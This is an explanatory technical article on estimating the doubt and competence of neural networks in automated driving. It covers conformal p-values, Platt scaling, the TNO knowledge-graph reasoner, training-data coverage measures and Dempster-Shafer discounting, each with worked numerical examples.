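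The rank guarantees that if a new observation comes from the same distribution as the calibration set, the probability that u is no higher than a threshold t is at most t. A system that reacts to doubts of 0.95 and above will therefore raise a false alarm for at most 5% of familiar vehicles on average. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* that p-values have the same interpretation whatever score they come from. A rank-based doubt therefore means the same for speed as for acceleration.

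The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have collected. For the set they have, the rate can be higher or lower, and Novello and colleagues give its distribution. With 19 calibration vehicles, there is a 13.5% chance that the true rate exceeds 10%. With 999 vehicles, the true rate lies between about 3.7% and 6.4% in 95% of cases. Bates and colleagues derive stricter p-values that are valid, with a chosen probability, for the particular calibration set used. In 20 trials reported in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), such corrections made high rates of false discoveries rarer but also reduced the share of anomalies detected.

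The guarantee requires the calibration data and new familiar data to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. A hundred snapshots of one truck do not meet this condition, so engineers should hold back whole vehicles or trips rather than single frames.

Ranks cannot distinguish between values beyond the calibration data. With 19 calibration vehicles, u never falls below 0.05, so 2 m/s² and 80 m/s² get the same doubt. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) fit a gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors from normal driving, which lets them set a threshold for a false-alarm rate as low as one in 10,000. This works only if the distribution fits the largest errors, where there are few observations to check it against.

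### Fitting doubt to past errors

Dividing by the peak and ranking both ignore how often the network is wrong. To take this into account, engineers can run the network on held-out recordings with known outcomes and mark each prediction as right or wrong. A logistic regression then relates the errors to how unusual the input was. With s = −ln(p(x)/p_max) as the measure of unusualness, the formula is

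doubt(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a + b × s))).

The fit picks the values of a and b that make the recorded errors most probable. This method is called Platt scaling, although its usual input is the classifier's own output, as *Reducing Overconfidence Predictions in Autonomous Driving Perception* (Melotti, Premebida and colleagues, 2022) explains. Suppose the fit gives a = −3 and b = 1. At accelerations of 0, 1 and 2 m/s², s is 0, 0.35 and 2.83, and the doubt is 0.05, 0.07 and 0.46. An ordinary acceleration of 1 m/s² now gets hardly more doubt than a steady speed. If b is close to 0, the likelihood of that feature doesn't help predict errors.

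Engineers can also do without a curve and measure the error rate in each band of likelihood. Suppose they have 10,000 held-out predictions:

| Likelihood divided by its peak | Predictions | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.5 | 7,700 | 462 | 6% |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 2,000 | 320 | 16% |
| Below 0.1 | 300 | 135 | 45% |

Accelerations of 0 and 1 m/s² fall in the top band and get a doubt of 0.06, while 2 m/s² falls in the bottom band and gets 0.45. Using bands requires no assumption about the curve's shape, but the doubt jumps at each boundary, and the rate is unreliable in a band with few predictions.

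In *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) allow for small samples by using an upper limit on the error rate instead of the measured rate. They group traffic-sign images by conditions such as rain and darkness rather than by likelihood, but the same calculation works for likelihood bands. Every group contains at least 200 images, and the true error rate lies below the limit with 99.9% confidence. For 200 images with no errors, the limit is 0.034, because a network with an error rate of 3.4% has a one in a thousand chance of classifying all 200 correctly. For the bottom band in the table, the limit is about 0.54, compared with a measured rate of 0.45.

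### What each number means

The four mappings give very different doubts for the same three accelerations:

| Acceleration | Division by the peak | Rank | Logistic curve | Error rate in band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s² | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 1 m/s² | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| 2 m/s² | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.45 |

The rank-based doubt of 0.95 at 2 m/s² means that few familiar vehicles look this unusual. It would be 0.95 whether the network were wrong 1% or 45% of the time at this acceleration. The two fitted mappings instead estimate the chance of an error, which is what a reasoner needs.

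Those estimates hold only while the relation between likelihood and error stays the same as in the recordings. The 300 predictions in the bottom band might all be for cars braking hard in ordinary traffic. On the road, a low likelihood can also come from a tracking error or from a type of vehicle that was missing from the training set. The network might be wrong in 10% or in 90% of those cases, and the doubt would be 0.45 either way. The limits Groß and colleagues calculate do not solve this, because all their images came from conditions within the network's intended use.

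*Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction* (Mao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) states two assumptions under which a fit carries over to new disturbances. The anomaly score must not fall as a disturbance gets worse, and situations with the same anomaly score and raw confidence must be about equally safe, whatever the disturbance.

This approach was tested on a small model car with a network that predicts from camera images whether the car will stay safe. The visual anomaly score is 0 when an image's reconstruction error is at or below average, and reaches 1 when the error is two standard deviations above average. A second score covers unusual steering and motion. The system uses both scores to adjust the network's confidence, and averages the network's predictions over slightly altered copies of each image.

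Mao and colleagues fitted the adjustment on artificially altered data and tested it with real darkness, blur, biased steering and processing delays. The average gap between stated confidence and observed frequency was 0.116, compared with 0.184 for the best existing method. The adjustment therefore worked to some extent under real disturbances, but the remaining gap is large, and tests of four disturbances on a model car are weak evidence of how it would perform on public roads.

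An average gap can also hide the errors that matter most. Suppose the doubts in the upper two bands are exactly right, but on the road the network is wrong 80% of the time in the bottom band instead of 45%. The bottom band holds only 3% of the predictions, so the average gap is about 0.01. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) therefore also uses the largest gap, which would be 0.35 here. It adds a measure that counts only overconfidence, because missed alarms are dangerous, unlike false ones.

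For measurements such as distance, an error in metres can be more useful than a probability of error. *ATOM-CBF* (2025) describes a method that uses calibration data to find the ratio of perception error to an uncertainty score, then multiplies each new input's score by that ratio. With a ratio of 2 metres per unit, a score of 3 gives an assumed error of 6 metres. The vehicle becomes more cautious on unfamiliar inputs, but the calibration data doesn't show that errors keep growing in proportion to the score.

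### Merging the features of one vehicle

With one density per feature, the TNO system gets several doubts for each vehicle, which it must merge because it makes only one prediction per vehicle. One option is to average them. In the harder of Paardekooper and colleagues' two test scenarios, only two features lay within the range of the training data. If a classifier had six features, two with a doubt of 0.1 and four with 0.95, the average would be 0.67. But an average works badly when only one feature is wrong. If an impossible sideways speed has a doubt of 1 and the other five features have doubts of 0, the average is only 0.17.

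Taking the highest doubt avoids this but causes more false alarms. With six independent features and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, 26% of familiar vehicles would trigger at least one alarm. Multiplying the lowest p-value by the number of features corrects for this. To keep the overall rate at 5%, an alarm then requires at least one of the six p-values to be 0.0083 or lower, which is only possible with at least 119 calibration vehicles.

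Another option is to multiply the densities and divide the product by its highest possible value. For six independent bell curves, this raises the average doubt on familiar vehicles from 0.29 to 0.88, because almost every vehicle is some distance from the peak on several features.

Fisher's rule combines several p-values by computing −2 × Σ ln uⱼ and comparing the result with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom per feature. Two p-values of 0.10 combine to 0.056. The rule assumes that the p-values are independent, but speed and following distance, for example, usually rise together. If two features always had the same p-value, the second would add no evidence, and the combined value should stay at 0.10 instead of falling to 0.056.

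*Anomaly Detection using Deep Reconstruction and Forecasting for Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes a compromise for a motion sensor with six readings. The method averages the errors for the three rotation rates and separately averages the errors for the three accelerations. It then fits a distribution to each average and sets a threshold that about 5% of normal values exceed.

The most dependable approach is probably to merge the features into one score before ranking. Engineers choose any merging rule, apply it to every vehicle in the calibration set and rank the new vehicle's merged score among the results. The number of features and the correlations between them affect calibration vehicles and new familiar vehicles equally, so the limit on false alarms holds without correction. The merging rule still determines what the system can detect. For example, a product of separate densities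 will miss a tailgating vehicle.

### Smoothing doubt over time

A tracking error that lasts for one frame can push the doubt to 1 and back again. Mao and colleagues average the reconstruction error over several frames to suppress brief fluctuations, such as those from a camera's automatic exposure. Stocco and Calzana use an autoregressive filter, which computes a weighted sum of past values. A simple way to smooth the doubt is

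D_t = 0.2 × d_t + 0.8 × D_(t−1),

where d_t is the doubt for the current frame and D_t is the smoothed doubt. A single frame with a doubt of 1 raises D from 0 to only 0.2. If the doubt jumps to 1 and stays there, D passes 0.5 after four frames and 0.9 after eleven. At ten frames per second, a car at 100 km/h travels about 31 metres in those eleven frames.

Multiplying error probabilities over time is risky because it assumes that errors in different frames are independent. If a network has a 30% chance of error in each of ten frames, multiplying gives about a six in a million chance that all ten are wrong, but fog or a dirty lens usually affects all ten frames. Groß and colleagues compared several ways of estimating the uncertainty of a majority vote over up to ten images of the same traffic sign. Multiplying the uncertainties of the individual images gave a highly overconfident estimate,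 and taking their maximum gave one that was too cautious.

A decision tree that also considered how many of the earlier answers agreed with the majority performed best. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the product and 0.059 for the maximum (lower is better).

Conformal p-values can also accumulate over time. Koutsoukos, in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, combines the p-values from a sliding window of frames into

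M = ∫₀¹ Π (ε × uᵢ^(ε−1)) dε.

M responds much more strongly to a run of fairly low p-values than to one extreme value. For a window of ten frames, M is about 0.2 if every p-value is 0.5. Replacing one of them with 0.001 raises M only to about 0.7, whereas ten p-values of 0.05 give an M of about 2,100.

The calculation treats the frames in the window as exchangeable. Koutsoukos acknowledges that successive frames are correlated and restricts the method to short windows in which the frames differ mainly by random noise. Even then, a familiar but slightly unusual truck can produce ten nearly identical p-values of 0.05 and cause a false alarm. About one familiar vehicle in twenty has a p-value that low. Engineers can limit these false alarms by computing M on complete held-out drives and ranking new values of M against those results.

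## How the TNO reasoner turns doubt into an estimate of competence

The TNO system merges the doubts about a vehicle's features into one doubt per vehicle. The decision to keep driving or hand over control concerns the whole traffic scene, so the system also needs a single number for the scene, which is the estimated competence of the network that predicts cut-ins.

The conference slides for *A hybrid-ai approach for competence assessment of automated driving functions* cover the calculation's use of importance and the handover threshold. The project report by Paardekooper and colleagues covers the system's three modules, one of the reasoner's rules and the traffic in the test scenarios. Neither source gives the normalisation of the likelihood, the weight for each level of importance or the value of the threshold, so any worked example has to assume them.

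### From observations to a knowledge graph

The first module, the intention predictor, combines the cut-in classifier with the feature uncertainty estimator, which is the density-based check on the classifier's inputs. According to the paper's abstract, the classifier learned from recordings of real road users cutting in.

The second module is the reasoner. It also receives observations about the road, such as whether there is an entry lane and how much of each lane is visible from the ego vehicle (the automated vehicle itself). It stores all this in a knowledge graph, where relations link entities, such as a truck and the lane it is driving on. Attributes hold an entity's properties, such as the truck's speed or the lane's visibility.

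An ontology defines which kinds of entities, relations and attributes the graph can contain. For example, it can define trucks and motorcycles as kinds of vehicle, so a rule about vehicles applies to both. The graph also adds context that measurements of a single vehicle lack. A truck on an empty road and a truck next to a busy entry lane may have the same speed and acceleration, but the graph links only the second truck's lane to an entry lane, so a rule can treat the two trucks differently.

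### Rules for doubt and importance

The reasoner adds information to the graph by applying if-then rules that engineers wrote by hand. Each rule is a Horn clause, which has one or more conditions and a single conclusion. When all the conditions are met, the reasoner adds the conclusion to the graph, where it can meet conditions of other rules.

TNO encoded its domain knowledge in GRAKN, a knowledge graph database with a built-in reasoner. One rule in the project report is roughly that if forward visibility is low, the uncertainty of an observation is high. Doubt can therefore come from a rule as well as from a density, which is useful when a measurement looks ordinary but is unreliable, such as the speed of a truck half hidden behind another.

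Other rules assign importance, which is a category such as high or low, whereas doubt is a number. An entry lane can be important because vehicles may merge from it, even if the system has a clear view of it. A vehicle far ahead can be unimportant even if its behaviour is unlike anything in the training data.

The slides build up an example graph, starting with a truck with the value 0.75 and then adding an entry lane with 0.9. The full graph also contains a second truck, a motorcycle and the ego vehicle's own lane, with the values 0.75, 0.9 and 0.1, presumably in that order. The values are probably doubts, since importance is not numerical.

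Rules written by hand can contradict each other. A later TNO system, which van der Ploeg, Braat and colleagues (2023), in *Connecting the Dots*, describe, resolves this by giving each conclusion a priority. It uses TypeDB, the successor to GRAKN. These are its rules on whether the ego vehicle may cross a lane marking:

| Priority | Condition | May cross? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The line is dashed | Yes |
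| 0 | The line is solid | No |
| 1 | The line is dashed and on the left of the ego vehicle's lane | No |
| 2 | As for priority 1, and an object is less than 20 m ahead | Yes |
| 3 | As for priority 1, and an oncoming vehicle in the left lane is less than 50 m away | No |
| 4 | The line is dashed and a pedestrian or cyclist is crossing the road | No |

Suppose a parked van is 15 m ahead, the line on the left is dashed, and a car is approaching in the left lane 40 m away. Four rules apply, two for crossing the line and two against. The highest-priority rule is against crossing, so the answer is "no". Once the car has passed, the rule about the object ahead has the highest priority and the answer becomes "yes". The system's path planner uses this answer as one influence on its choice of path.

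The example also shows that such rules require a lot of manual work, since a single question takes six of them. The distances in the rules are sharp limits, so the answer can change when the van is 19.9 m away instead of 20.1 m. Van der Ploeg and colleagues assumed perfect sensors in their simulations, so their results give little indication of how well such rules work when the observations are doubtful.

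### Averaging the graph into one number

The third module, competence assessment, reduces the graph to a single value. According to the slides, it combines the doubt and importance values in a weighted average. The project report describes the calculation differently, as a weighted average "over the importance" of all entities and attributes, and does not mention doubt at this point. One way to reconcile the two descriptions is to use importance as the weight of each doubt:

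competence = 1 − Σ (wᵢ × dᵢ) / Σ wᵢ,

where dᵢ is the doubt about entity or attribute i, and wᵢ is its weight.

Suppose the motorcycle and the entry lane in the slides' example have high importance, with a weight of 3, and the other three entities have low importance, with a weight of 1. The weighted doubts add up to 3 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.9 + 0.75 + 0.75 + 0.1 = 7.0, and the weights add up to 9, so the average doubt is 0.78 and the competence is 0.22. With equal weights, the average doubt would be 0.68 and the competence 0.32.

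The slides' wording would also fit a formula in which importance lowers competence directly. For instance, the system could set high importance to 1, average doubt and importance for each entity, and then average the results over all entities. An entry lane with high importance and a doubt of 0.1 would then count as 0.55. Competence would therefore drop at every entry lane, even one in full view, whereas in the first formula raising an entity's weight lowers competence only if the doubt about that entity is above the average for the graph.

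### The forecast and the handover threshold

The module then forecasts competence two seconds ahead by fitting a straight line to the last N competence values and extending it. According to the slides, the human driver should take over when competence falls below a threshold τ, and the project report applies this test to the forecast. TNO's *Situation awareness* presents the system as a proof of concept and explains that a few seconds' warning may be enough for a driver to take control safely.

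Suppose that N is 5, the values are half a second apart and the threshold is 0.6. If competence has fallen steadily from 0.95 to 0.75, the line drops by 0.1 per second and reaches 0.55 two seconds from now. The system therefore requests a handover now, 1.5 seconds before competence would reach 0.6.

The forecast can't warn of a sudden change, such as a drop in competence from 0.9 to 0.5 between two measurements when a motorcycle comes into view, because the line has no earlier trend to follow. A smaller drop can cause a false alarm. Suppose visibility gets slightly worse and competence falls from 0.9 to 0.7, then stays there. When the last five values are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, the line predicts a competence of 0.46 two seconds later. The system would call for a handover although competence never falls below 0.7. Using more values reduces the effect of a single drop, but it also delays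 the response to a real decline.

The method forecasts competence by extending the trend in past competence values. It does not predict how the traffic will develop, so a truck about to merge from an entry lane affects the forecast only if it has already affected the competence value.

### Two simulated scenarios

Paardekooper and colleagues tested the system on two scenarios in CARLA, a driving simulator. In both, they assessed competence at the moment another vehicle cut in.

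In the first scenario, a single vehicle cuts in on an otherwise empty road. The researchers chose its speed, distance and driving style so that it would pose no risk, but some of the classifier's input features were still uncertain. Without the reasoner, competence would have been 1 minus the feature uncertainty, and the system would have called for a handover. The reasoner produced a higher competence estimate because the vehicle was far away and the lane was clearly visible.

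The weighted average shows how this could happen. Suppose the vehicle has a doubt of 0.7 and a weight of 1, while the visible lane has a doubt of 0.1 and a weight of 3. The average doubt is (0.7 + 0.3)/4 = 0.25, so competence is 0.75. Without the reasoner, competence would be 0.3. The vehicle's low weight raises competence only because the graph contains another entity with a low doubt. If the vehicle were the only entity, its weight would cancel out and competence would remain at 0.3.

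Whether the higher value is a better estimate of competence is debatable. A wrong prediction about a distant vehicle is less dangerous because the ego vehicle has more time to react, but the distance doesn't make the network any better at handling unfamiliar inputs. The value therefore mixes the reliability of the prediction with the consequences of an error, and the conclusion in the slides is that the reasoner improves the estimate of *risk*. Risk may well be the better basis for a handover decision, but a planner that uses the value as a measure of reliability could rely too heavily on a prediction about a distant vehicle.

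The second scenario is modelled on the accident near Bathmen. Two trucks and a motorcycle are in the right-hand lane, and another truck is approaching on an entry lane. The ego vehicle is in the left lane, and the vehicles on its right block its view of the approaching truck. Most of the classifier's features lie outside the range of the training data, and the training set contained no motorcycles, so the network might misread how a motorcycle moves. The reasoner assigned a low competence, which Paardekooper and colleagues attribute to the high doubt about the motorcycle and the high importance of the entry lane.

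This scenario combines too many difficulties to show how much the reasoner contributed. Only two features were inside the training range, so the estimator alone would probably have led to a handover. Separating the effects of the motorcycle and the entry lane would require further runs without one or the other. The first scenario shows more about the reasoner's contribution, because there the reasoner changed the outcome by canceling a warning. But a reasoner that cancels warnings has to be right about which ones are harmless, and one example designed to be harmless is weak evidence of that.

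The two scenarios show how the system works but do not provide an error rate. Paardekooper and colleagues call the network's output in the second scenario unreliable because the situation is unfamiliar, but they do not report whether the network predicted the cut-in wrongly. The network learned from real traffic but was tested in the CARLA simulator, so some of the unfamiliarity may come from the way CARLA moves its vehicles. The slides list real-life data and more varied test cases as next steps.

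### How harmless vehicles hide a doubtful one

Averaging over the whole graph can hide a single serious problem, just as averaging over the features of one vehicle can. Suppose one vehicle has a doubt of 0.9 and a weight of 3, and four others each have a doubt of 0.1 and a weight of 1. The average doubt is (2.7 + 0.4)/7 = 0.44, so competence is 0.56. If the threshold is 0.6, the system still calls for a handover.

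Now ten more harmless vehicles come into range, each with a doubt of 0.1 and a weight of 1. The average doubt falls to (2.7 + 1.4)/17 = 0.24 and competence rises to 0.76, so there is no handover. Nothing about the doubtful vehicle has changed, and the heavier traffic probably leaves less room to avoid it. One additional harmless vehicle would have been enough to prevent the handover, because it raises competence to exactly 0.6, which is not below the threshold.

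Giving the doubtful vehicle a higher weight solves the problem only for a given amount of traffic. To trigger a handover, its weight would have to be above 8.4 with 14 harmless vehicles and above 24 with 40.

The average also depends on how engineers construct the graph. If they divide one clearly visible lane into ten segments, the graph gains nine entities with low doubt, and the estimate of competence goes up although the road is the same.

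Paardekooper and colleagues acknowledge that the average, the straight-line forecast and the simple threshold are limitations. They suggest graph neural networks as a possible improvement. Such a network updates the attributes of the relations in a graph, uses those to update the entities, and then computes a value for the whole graph. It could learn from simulated driving how much weight to give each entity, instead of using fixed weights.

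The proposed network would output a level of caution, which covers more than doubt about a prediction. For example, the prediction that a cyclist on a narrow road will ride straight on may well be correct, but the ego vehicle should still leave plenty of room when overtaking. Engineers could build some knowledge into the network directly, such as that a motorcycle behind the ego vehicle calls for extra caution because motorcycles tend to go faster than cars. But the learned parts could fail on unfamiliar graphs, just as the cut-in classifier can fail on unfamiliar vehicles, so the system would need to monitor them as well.

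### Counting similar scenes in the training data

In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat and colleagues estimate competence by counting how often a similar traffic scene occurs in the training data. The network they assess is a trajectory planner, which computes a path for the ego vehicle. For a scene s, they define

competence(s) = coverage(s) × (1 − complexity(s)).

Braat and colleagues used data from the public nuPlan collection, including 179,144 snapshots from Singapore and 72,480 from Boston, taken half a second apart. They converted each snapshot into a knowledge graph of the scene. Each graph includes the roads within 50 m of the ego vehicle, with lanes divided into segments of up to 10 m. The software links every road user to the lane segment it overlaps most.

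A database query then searches each graph for nine patterns. For example, two consecutive lane segments count as a straight road. The table shows the percentage of scenes that contain each pattern, calculated from Braat and colleagues' counts.

| Pattern | Singapore | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle on a straight road | 65.2 | 70.1 |
| Ego vehicle approaching an intersection | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Ego vehicle crossing an intersection | 64.2 | 61.6 |
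| Another vehicle behind | 18.3 | 44.9 |
| Another vehicle ahead | 10.9 | 33.9 |
| Ego vehicle approaching a pedestrian crossing | 2.9 | 15.4 |
| Ego vehicle on a roundabout | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Ego vehicle entering a roundabout | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Ego vehicle leaving a roundabout | 0.05 | 0.09 |

The percentages add up to more than 100 because a scene can match several patterns. A scene in which the ego vehicle approaches an intersection behind another car, for example, matches at least two. Braat and colleagues therefore count combinations of patterns. About 3% of the Singapore scenes and 2% of the Boston scenes match no pattern, including one in which the ego vehicle appears to be in a car park.

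Coverage measures whether the training data contain enough scenes with the same combination:

coverage(s) = min(n, c(s)) / n,

where c(s) is the number of such scenes and n is the number considered sufficient. If n is 2,000, a combination with 500 scenes has a coverage of 0.25. A combination with 2,000 scenes has a coverage of 1, as does one with 50,000.

Braat and colleagues set n to the average count per combination, which is above 2,000 in the Singapore data. This spreads the coverage values well between 0 and 1, but it isn't based on how many examples a planner needs. At two snapshots per second, 2,000 scenes are less than 17 minutes of driving. If many of them come from the same few streets, the count overstates how varied the planner's examples are.

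Complexity is the average of three scores. The first depends on how many different types of element the scene contains. The second counts obstacles such as traffic cones and barriers. The third reflects how much attention other road users demand, and before scaling it is

v × Σ (0.5 × e^(−|x|) + 0.5 × e^(−|z|)) × ln(1 + e^t),

where v is the ego vehicle's speed, x and z are the distances to another road user along and across the road, and t is a constant for that type of road user. The sum runs over all road users in the scene.

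This formula gives odd results if the distances are in metres. The distance to a car directly ahead makes almost no difference, since z is 0 and the expression in the first brackets only falls from 0.503 at 5 m to 0.500 at 45 m. When the ego vehicle is standing still, v is 0 and the other road users add nothing to the complexity, even if pedestrians are walking around the vehicle.

Each of the three scores is scaled so that its lowest value in the dataset becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. The highest average was about 0.55, so a scene in this data with full coverage has a competence of at least 0.45. Incomplete coverage can reduce competence below that. For example, a scene with a complexity of 0.2 and a coverage of 0.25 has a competence of 0.25 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.2. With full coverage, its competence would be 0.8.

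Braat and colleagues intended complex scenes to need more training examples than simple ones. The formula achieves this only in part, because coverage stops rising at n. A scene with a complexity of 0.5 can never have a competence above 0.5, even if the training set contains a million similar scenes. Braat and colleagues point out that a complexity of 1 always gives a competence of 0, and they want to change the formula so that high coverage can make up for high complexity.

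The count and the earlier density estimate detect different gaps in the training data. If a planner's training data contain hardly any roundabouts, its coverage at a roundabout is low, while a density fitted to the speeds and accelerations of single vehicles may show nothing unusual. But the nine patterns do not distinguish between types of vehicle, so replacing a car ahead with a motorcycle leaves the coverage unchanged, even if the training set contains no motorcycles.

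### How closely competence matched the planner's errors

To test the measure, Braat and colleagues trained a planner on the Singapore data and applied it to Boston. They calculated coverage from the Singapore data only, because the planner had not learned from the Boston recordings. They then compared the estimated competence for each scene with the planner's error, measured against the path the ego vehicle took in the recording.

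| Error measure | Correlation with competence | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate: final position more than 2 m off | −0.103 | 0.0012 |
| Average distance from the recorded path | −0.092 | 0.0035 |
| Distance at the final position | −0.087 | 0.0059 |
| Distance at the final position, adjusted for the planner's confidence | −0.090 | 0.0046 |

A correlation of −1 would mean that errors fall in a perfectly straight line as competence rises, and 0 would mean no linear relation. The correlations have the expected sign, and the low p-values mean that chance alone would rarely produce values this far from 0. But the correlations are very weak. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one quantity that a linear relation with the other accounts for. Here that share is about 1%, so competence hardly helps predict the error in a particular scene.

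The p-values also suggest that the test used far fewer scenes than the full Boston dataset contains. About 1,000 independent scenes would produce correlations and p-values of this size. With all 72,480 scenes, a correlation of −0.1 would have a p-value of practically zero. If some of the scenes were consecutive snapshots from the same drive, they were not independent, and the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest.

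The miss rate also makes it harder to set a threshold. Braat and colleagues grouped the scenes by competence in steps of 0.2 and found that the miss rate rose from the lowest group to the group between 0.4 and 0.6. A system with a threshold of 0.4 would therefore reject the lowest group but accept scenes in which the planner missed more often.

Braat and colleagues offer two explanations for the weak relation. A planner can handle an unfamiliar scene correctly, as in one low-competence example where the ego vehicle only had to stay stopped behind another vehicle. The graphs and patterns may also omit things that affect the planner. For example, traffic keeps left in Singapore and right in Boston, so a planner trained in one city meets mirror-image traffic in the other. None of the nine patterns records this difference, so an ordinary Boston street can get full coverage.

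Aranjuelo, Arnautovic and colleagues (2025), in *D3.3 Report on final AI algorithm development*, describe the same measure as part of AITHENA, an EU project on trustworthy AI for vehicles. They list eight patterns, leaving out the one for a vehicle behind, but report identical correlations. Removing a pattern would merge some combinations and change their coverage, so the figures probably come from one experiment and do not independently confirm the result.

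Aranjuelo and colleagues see an advantage in being able to trace a low competence value to either poor coverage or high complexity. They also warn that engineers choose the patterns by hand and may favour some kinds of traffic over others. The method also needs the planner's training data, which could be an obstacle for a manufacturer whose planner supplier will not share it.

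## Other rules for combining doubts

The weighted average in the TNO system can stay low even when the prediction for one vehicle is very doubtful, if enough harmless vehicles are nearby. Engineers could instead use the highest doubt in the scene or calculate the probability that at least one prediction is wrong.

### The highest doubt and the chance of any error

Adding vehicles with low doubt doesn't lower the maximum. In the scene with one vehicle at a doubt of 0.9 and four at 0.1, the maximum is 0.9 no matter how many more vehicles at 0.1 arrive.

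The other rule treats each doubt as the probability that a prediction is wrong. If errors are independent, multiplying the probabilities of being right gives the chance that every prediction is right, so the chance of at least one error is

1 − ∏(1 − dᵢ).

For the five vehicles this is 1 − 0.1 × 0.9⁴ = 0.93. The table compares the rules on four scenes, with a weight of 3 for the vehicle at 0.9 and 1 for all others. With a competence threshold of 0.6, the system calls for a handover when the combined doubt is above 0.4.

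| Doubts in the scene | Weighted average | Maximum | At least one error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.9, four at 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| One at 0.9, fourteen at 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Fourteen at 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.77 |
| Ten at 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.99 |

With fourteen harmless vehicles, the independence rule causes a false alarm. Its value of 0.77 is the correct probability that at least one of fourteen predictions with a 10% error rate is wrong, but an error about a harmless vehicle rarely matters. Five such vehicles give 0.41, so the system would request a handover on almost any busy motorway. The maximum has the opposite weakness, because it gives ten moderately doubtful vehicles the same value as one, although several of the ten predictions are likely to be wrong.

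Neither rule takes importance into account. In TNO's scenario with a distant vehicle cutting in on an empty road, both would let that vehicle's doubt trigger the handover that the reasoner avoided. One remedy is to multiply each doubt by rᵢ, the probability that an error about that vehicle would be dangerous:

1 − ∏(1 − rᵢ × dᵢ).

Statisticians call this form a noisy-OR. If r is 0.05 for each of the fourteen harmless vehicles, the result is 0.07. Adding a vehicle with a doubt of 0.9 and an r of 0.9 raises the result to 0.82. The result therefore rises sharply with one dangerous vehicle but only slightly with heavy traffic. However, engineers have to estimate r for every kind of vehicle and situation.

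### Fog and other shared causes

Fog can spoil the predictions for all vehicles at once, so the errors are not independent. Suppose that fog has an 8% chance of making all fourteen predictions wrong together, and that otherwise each prediction independently has a 2.2% chance of being wrong. The doubt about each vehicle is still 0.1, but the chance of at least one error is about a third, instead of the 0.77 for independent errors, because the errors are clustered in fewer scenes.

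If nothing is known about how the errors are related, the chance of at least one error can be anywhere from the highest doubt to the sum of the doubts, capped at 1. For the fourteen vehicles, this range is 0.1 to 1. The chance equals the highest doubt when the most doubtful prediction is wrong whenever any other prediction is wrong.

Assuming independence is cautious for this calculation, but it is dangerous when a system relies on one component to make up for the failure of another. If a camera and a lidar each have a 10% chance of missing a truck, independence implies a 1% chance that both miss it. If there is an 8% chance that fog blinds both, the chance that both miss the truck is at least 8%.

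### Discounting in Dempster-Shafer theory

Discounting applies the doubt to the network's prediction, which the rules so far do not use. The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which represents evidence by distributing a total mass of 1 over sets of possibilities. Mass on the set "car or motorcycle" represents evidence that the object is one of the two, without favouring either.

*Deep evidential fusion with uncertainty quantification and contextual discounting* (2023) describes discounting as a weighted sum of the source's masses and complete ignorance. The source's weight is its reliability, which is 1 minus the doubt. Suppose a classifier gives "car" 0.9 and "motorcycle" 0.1, and the doubt is 0.4. Multiplying both values by 0.6 leaves 0.54 and 0.06, and the remaining 0.40 goes to "either". A simpler method would split the 0.40 equally between the two categories.

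| | Car | Motorcycle | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's output | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 |
| After discounting | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.40 |
| Mixed with a uniform guess | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |

After discounting, the probability of a car can be anywhere between 0.54 and 0.94, depending on how much of the undecided mass is assigned to it. The uniform guess reduces this range to a single value, 0.74, but a fully trusted classifier would output the same value for a vehicle of slightly ambiguous shape. The reasoner therefore can't use this number to distinguish an ambiguous vehicle from a classifier that is unreliable on this input.

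The uniform guess also depends on how engineers define the categories. If they split "car" into "hatchback" and "saloon", two of the three categories are cars. The guess then adds 0.27 instead of 0.20 to the cars, for a total of 0.81, although the evidence is the same. Discounting still gives the two kinds of car 0.54 together.

The difference affects the result when a second source is added. Dempster's rule multiplies the masses of every pair of statements, one from each source, and assigns each product to what the two statements have in common. It then discards the products of contradictory pairs and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose a radar assigns 0.7 to "motorcycle" and 0.3 to "either". Combining it with the discounted classifier gives 0.26 for "car", 0.55 for "motorcycle" and 0.19 for "either". Combining it with the uniform mixture gives 0.46 for "car" and 0.54 for "motorcycle".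 These two values are close because the mixture counts some of the missing knowledge as evidence for a car, which offsets part of the radar's evidence for a motorcycle.

A system that needs a single probability can split the undecided mass evenly at the end. *Evaluating Evidential Reliability In Pattern Recognition Based On Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets* (2024) describes this step, called the pignistic transformation. For the classifier alone, the transformation gives a car a probability of 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74, the same as the uniform guess. After combination with the radar, it gives a motorcycle 0.64. Keeping the ignorance separate is therefore useful only if the system combines its sources before converting the masses.

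*Medical Image Segmentation with Belief Function Theory and Deep Learning* (2023) explains that discounting also makes it possible to combine sources that completely contradict each other. If one source is certain of a car and another of a motorcycle, Dempster's rule discards all the belief as contradictory and has nothing left to rescale. With a doubt of 0.1 about the first source and 0.5 about the second, the combined belief is 0.82 for a car, 0.09 for a motorcycle and 0.09 undecided between them. Dempster's rule still assumes independent sources, so fog that misleads both will make the combined result too confident.

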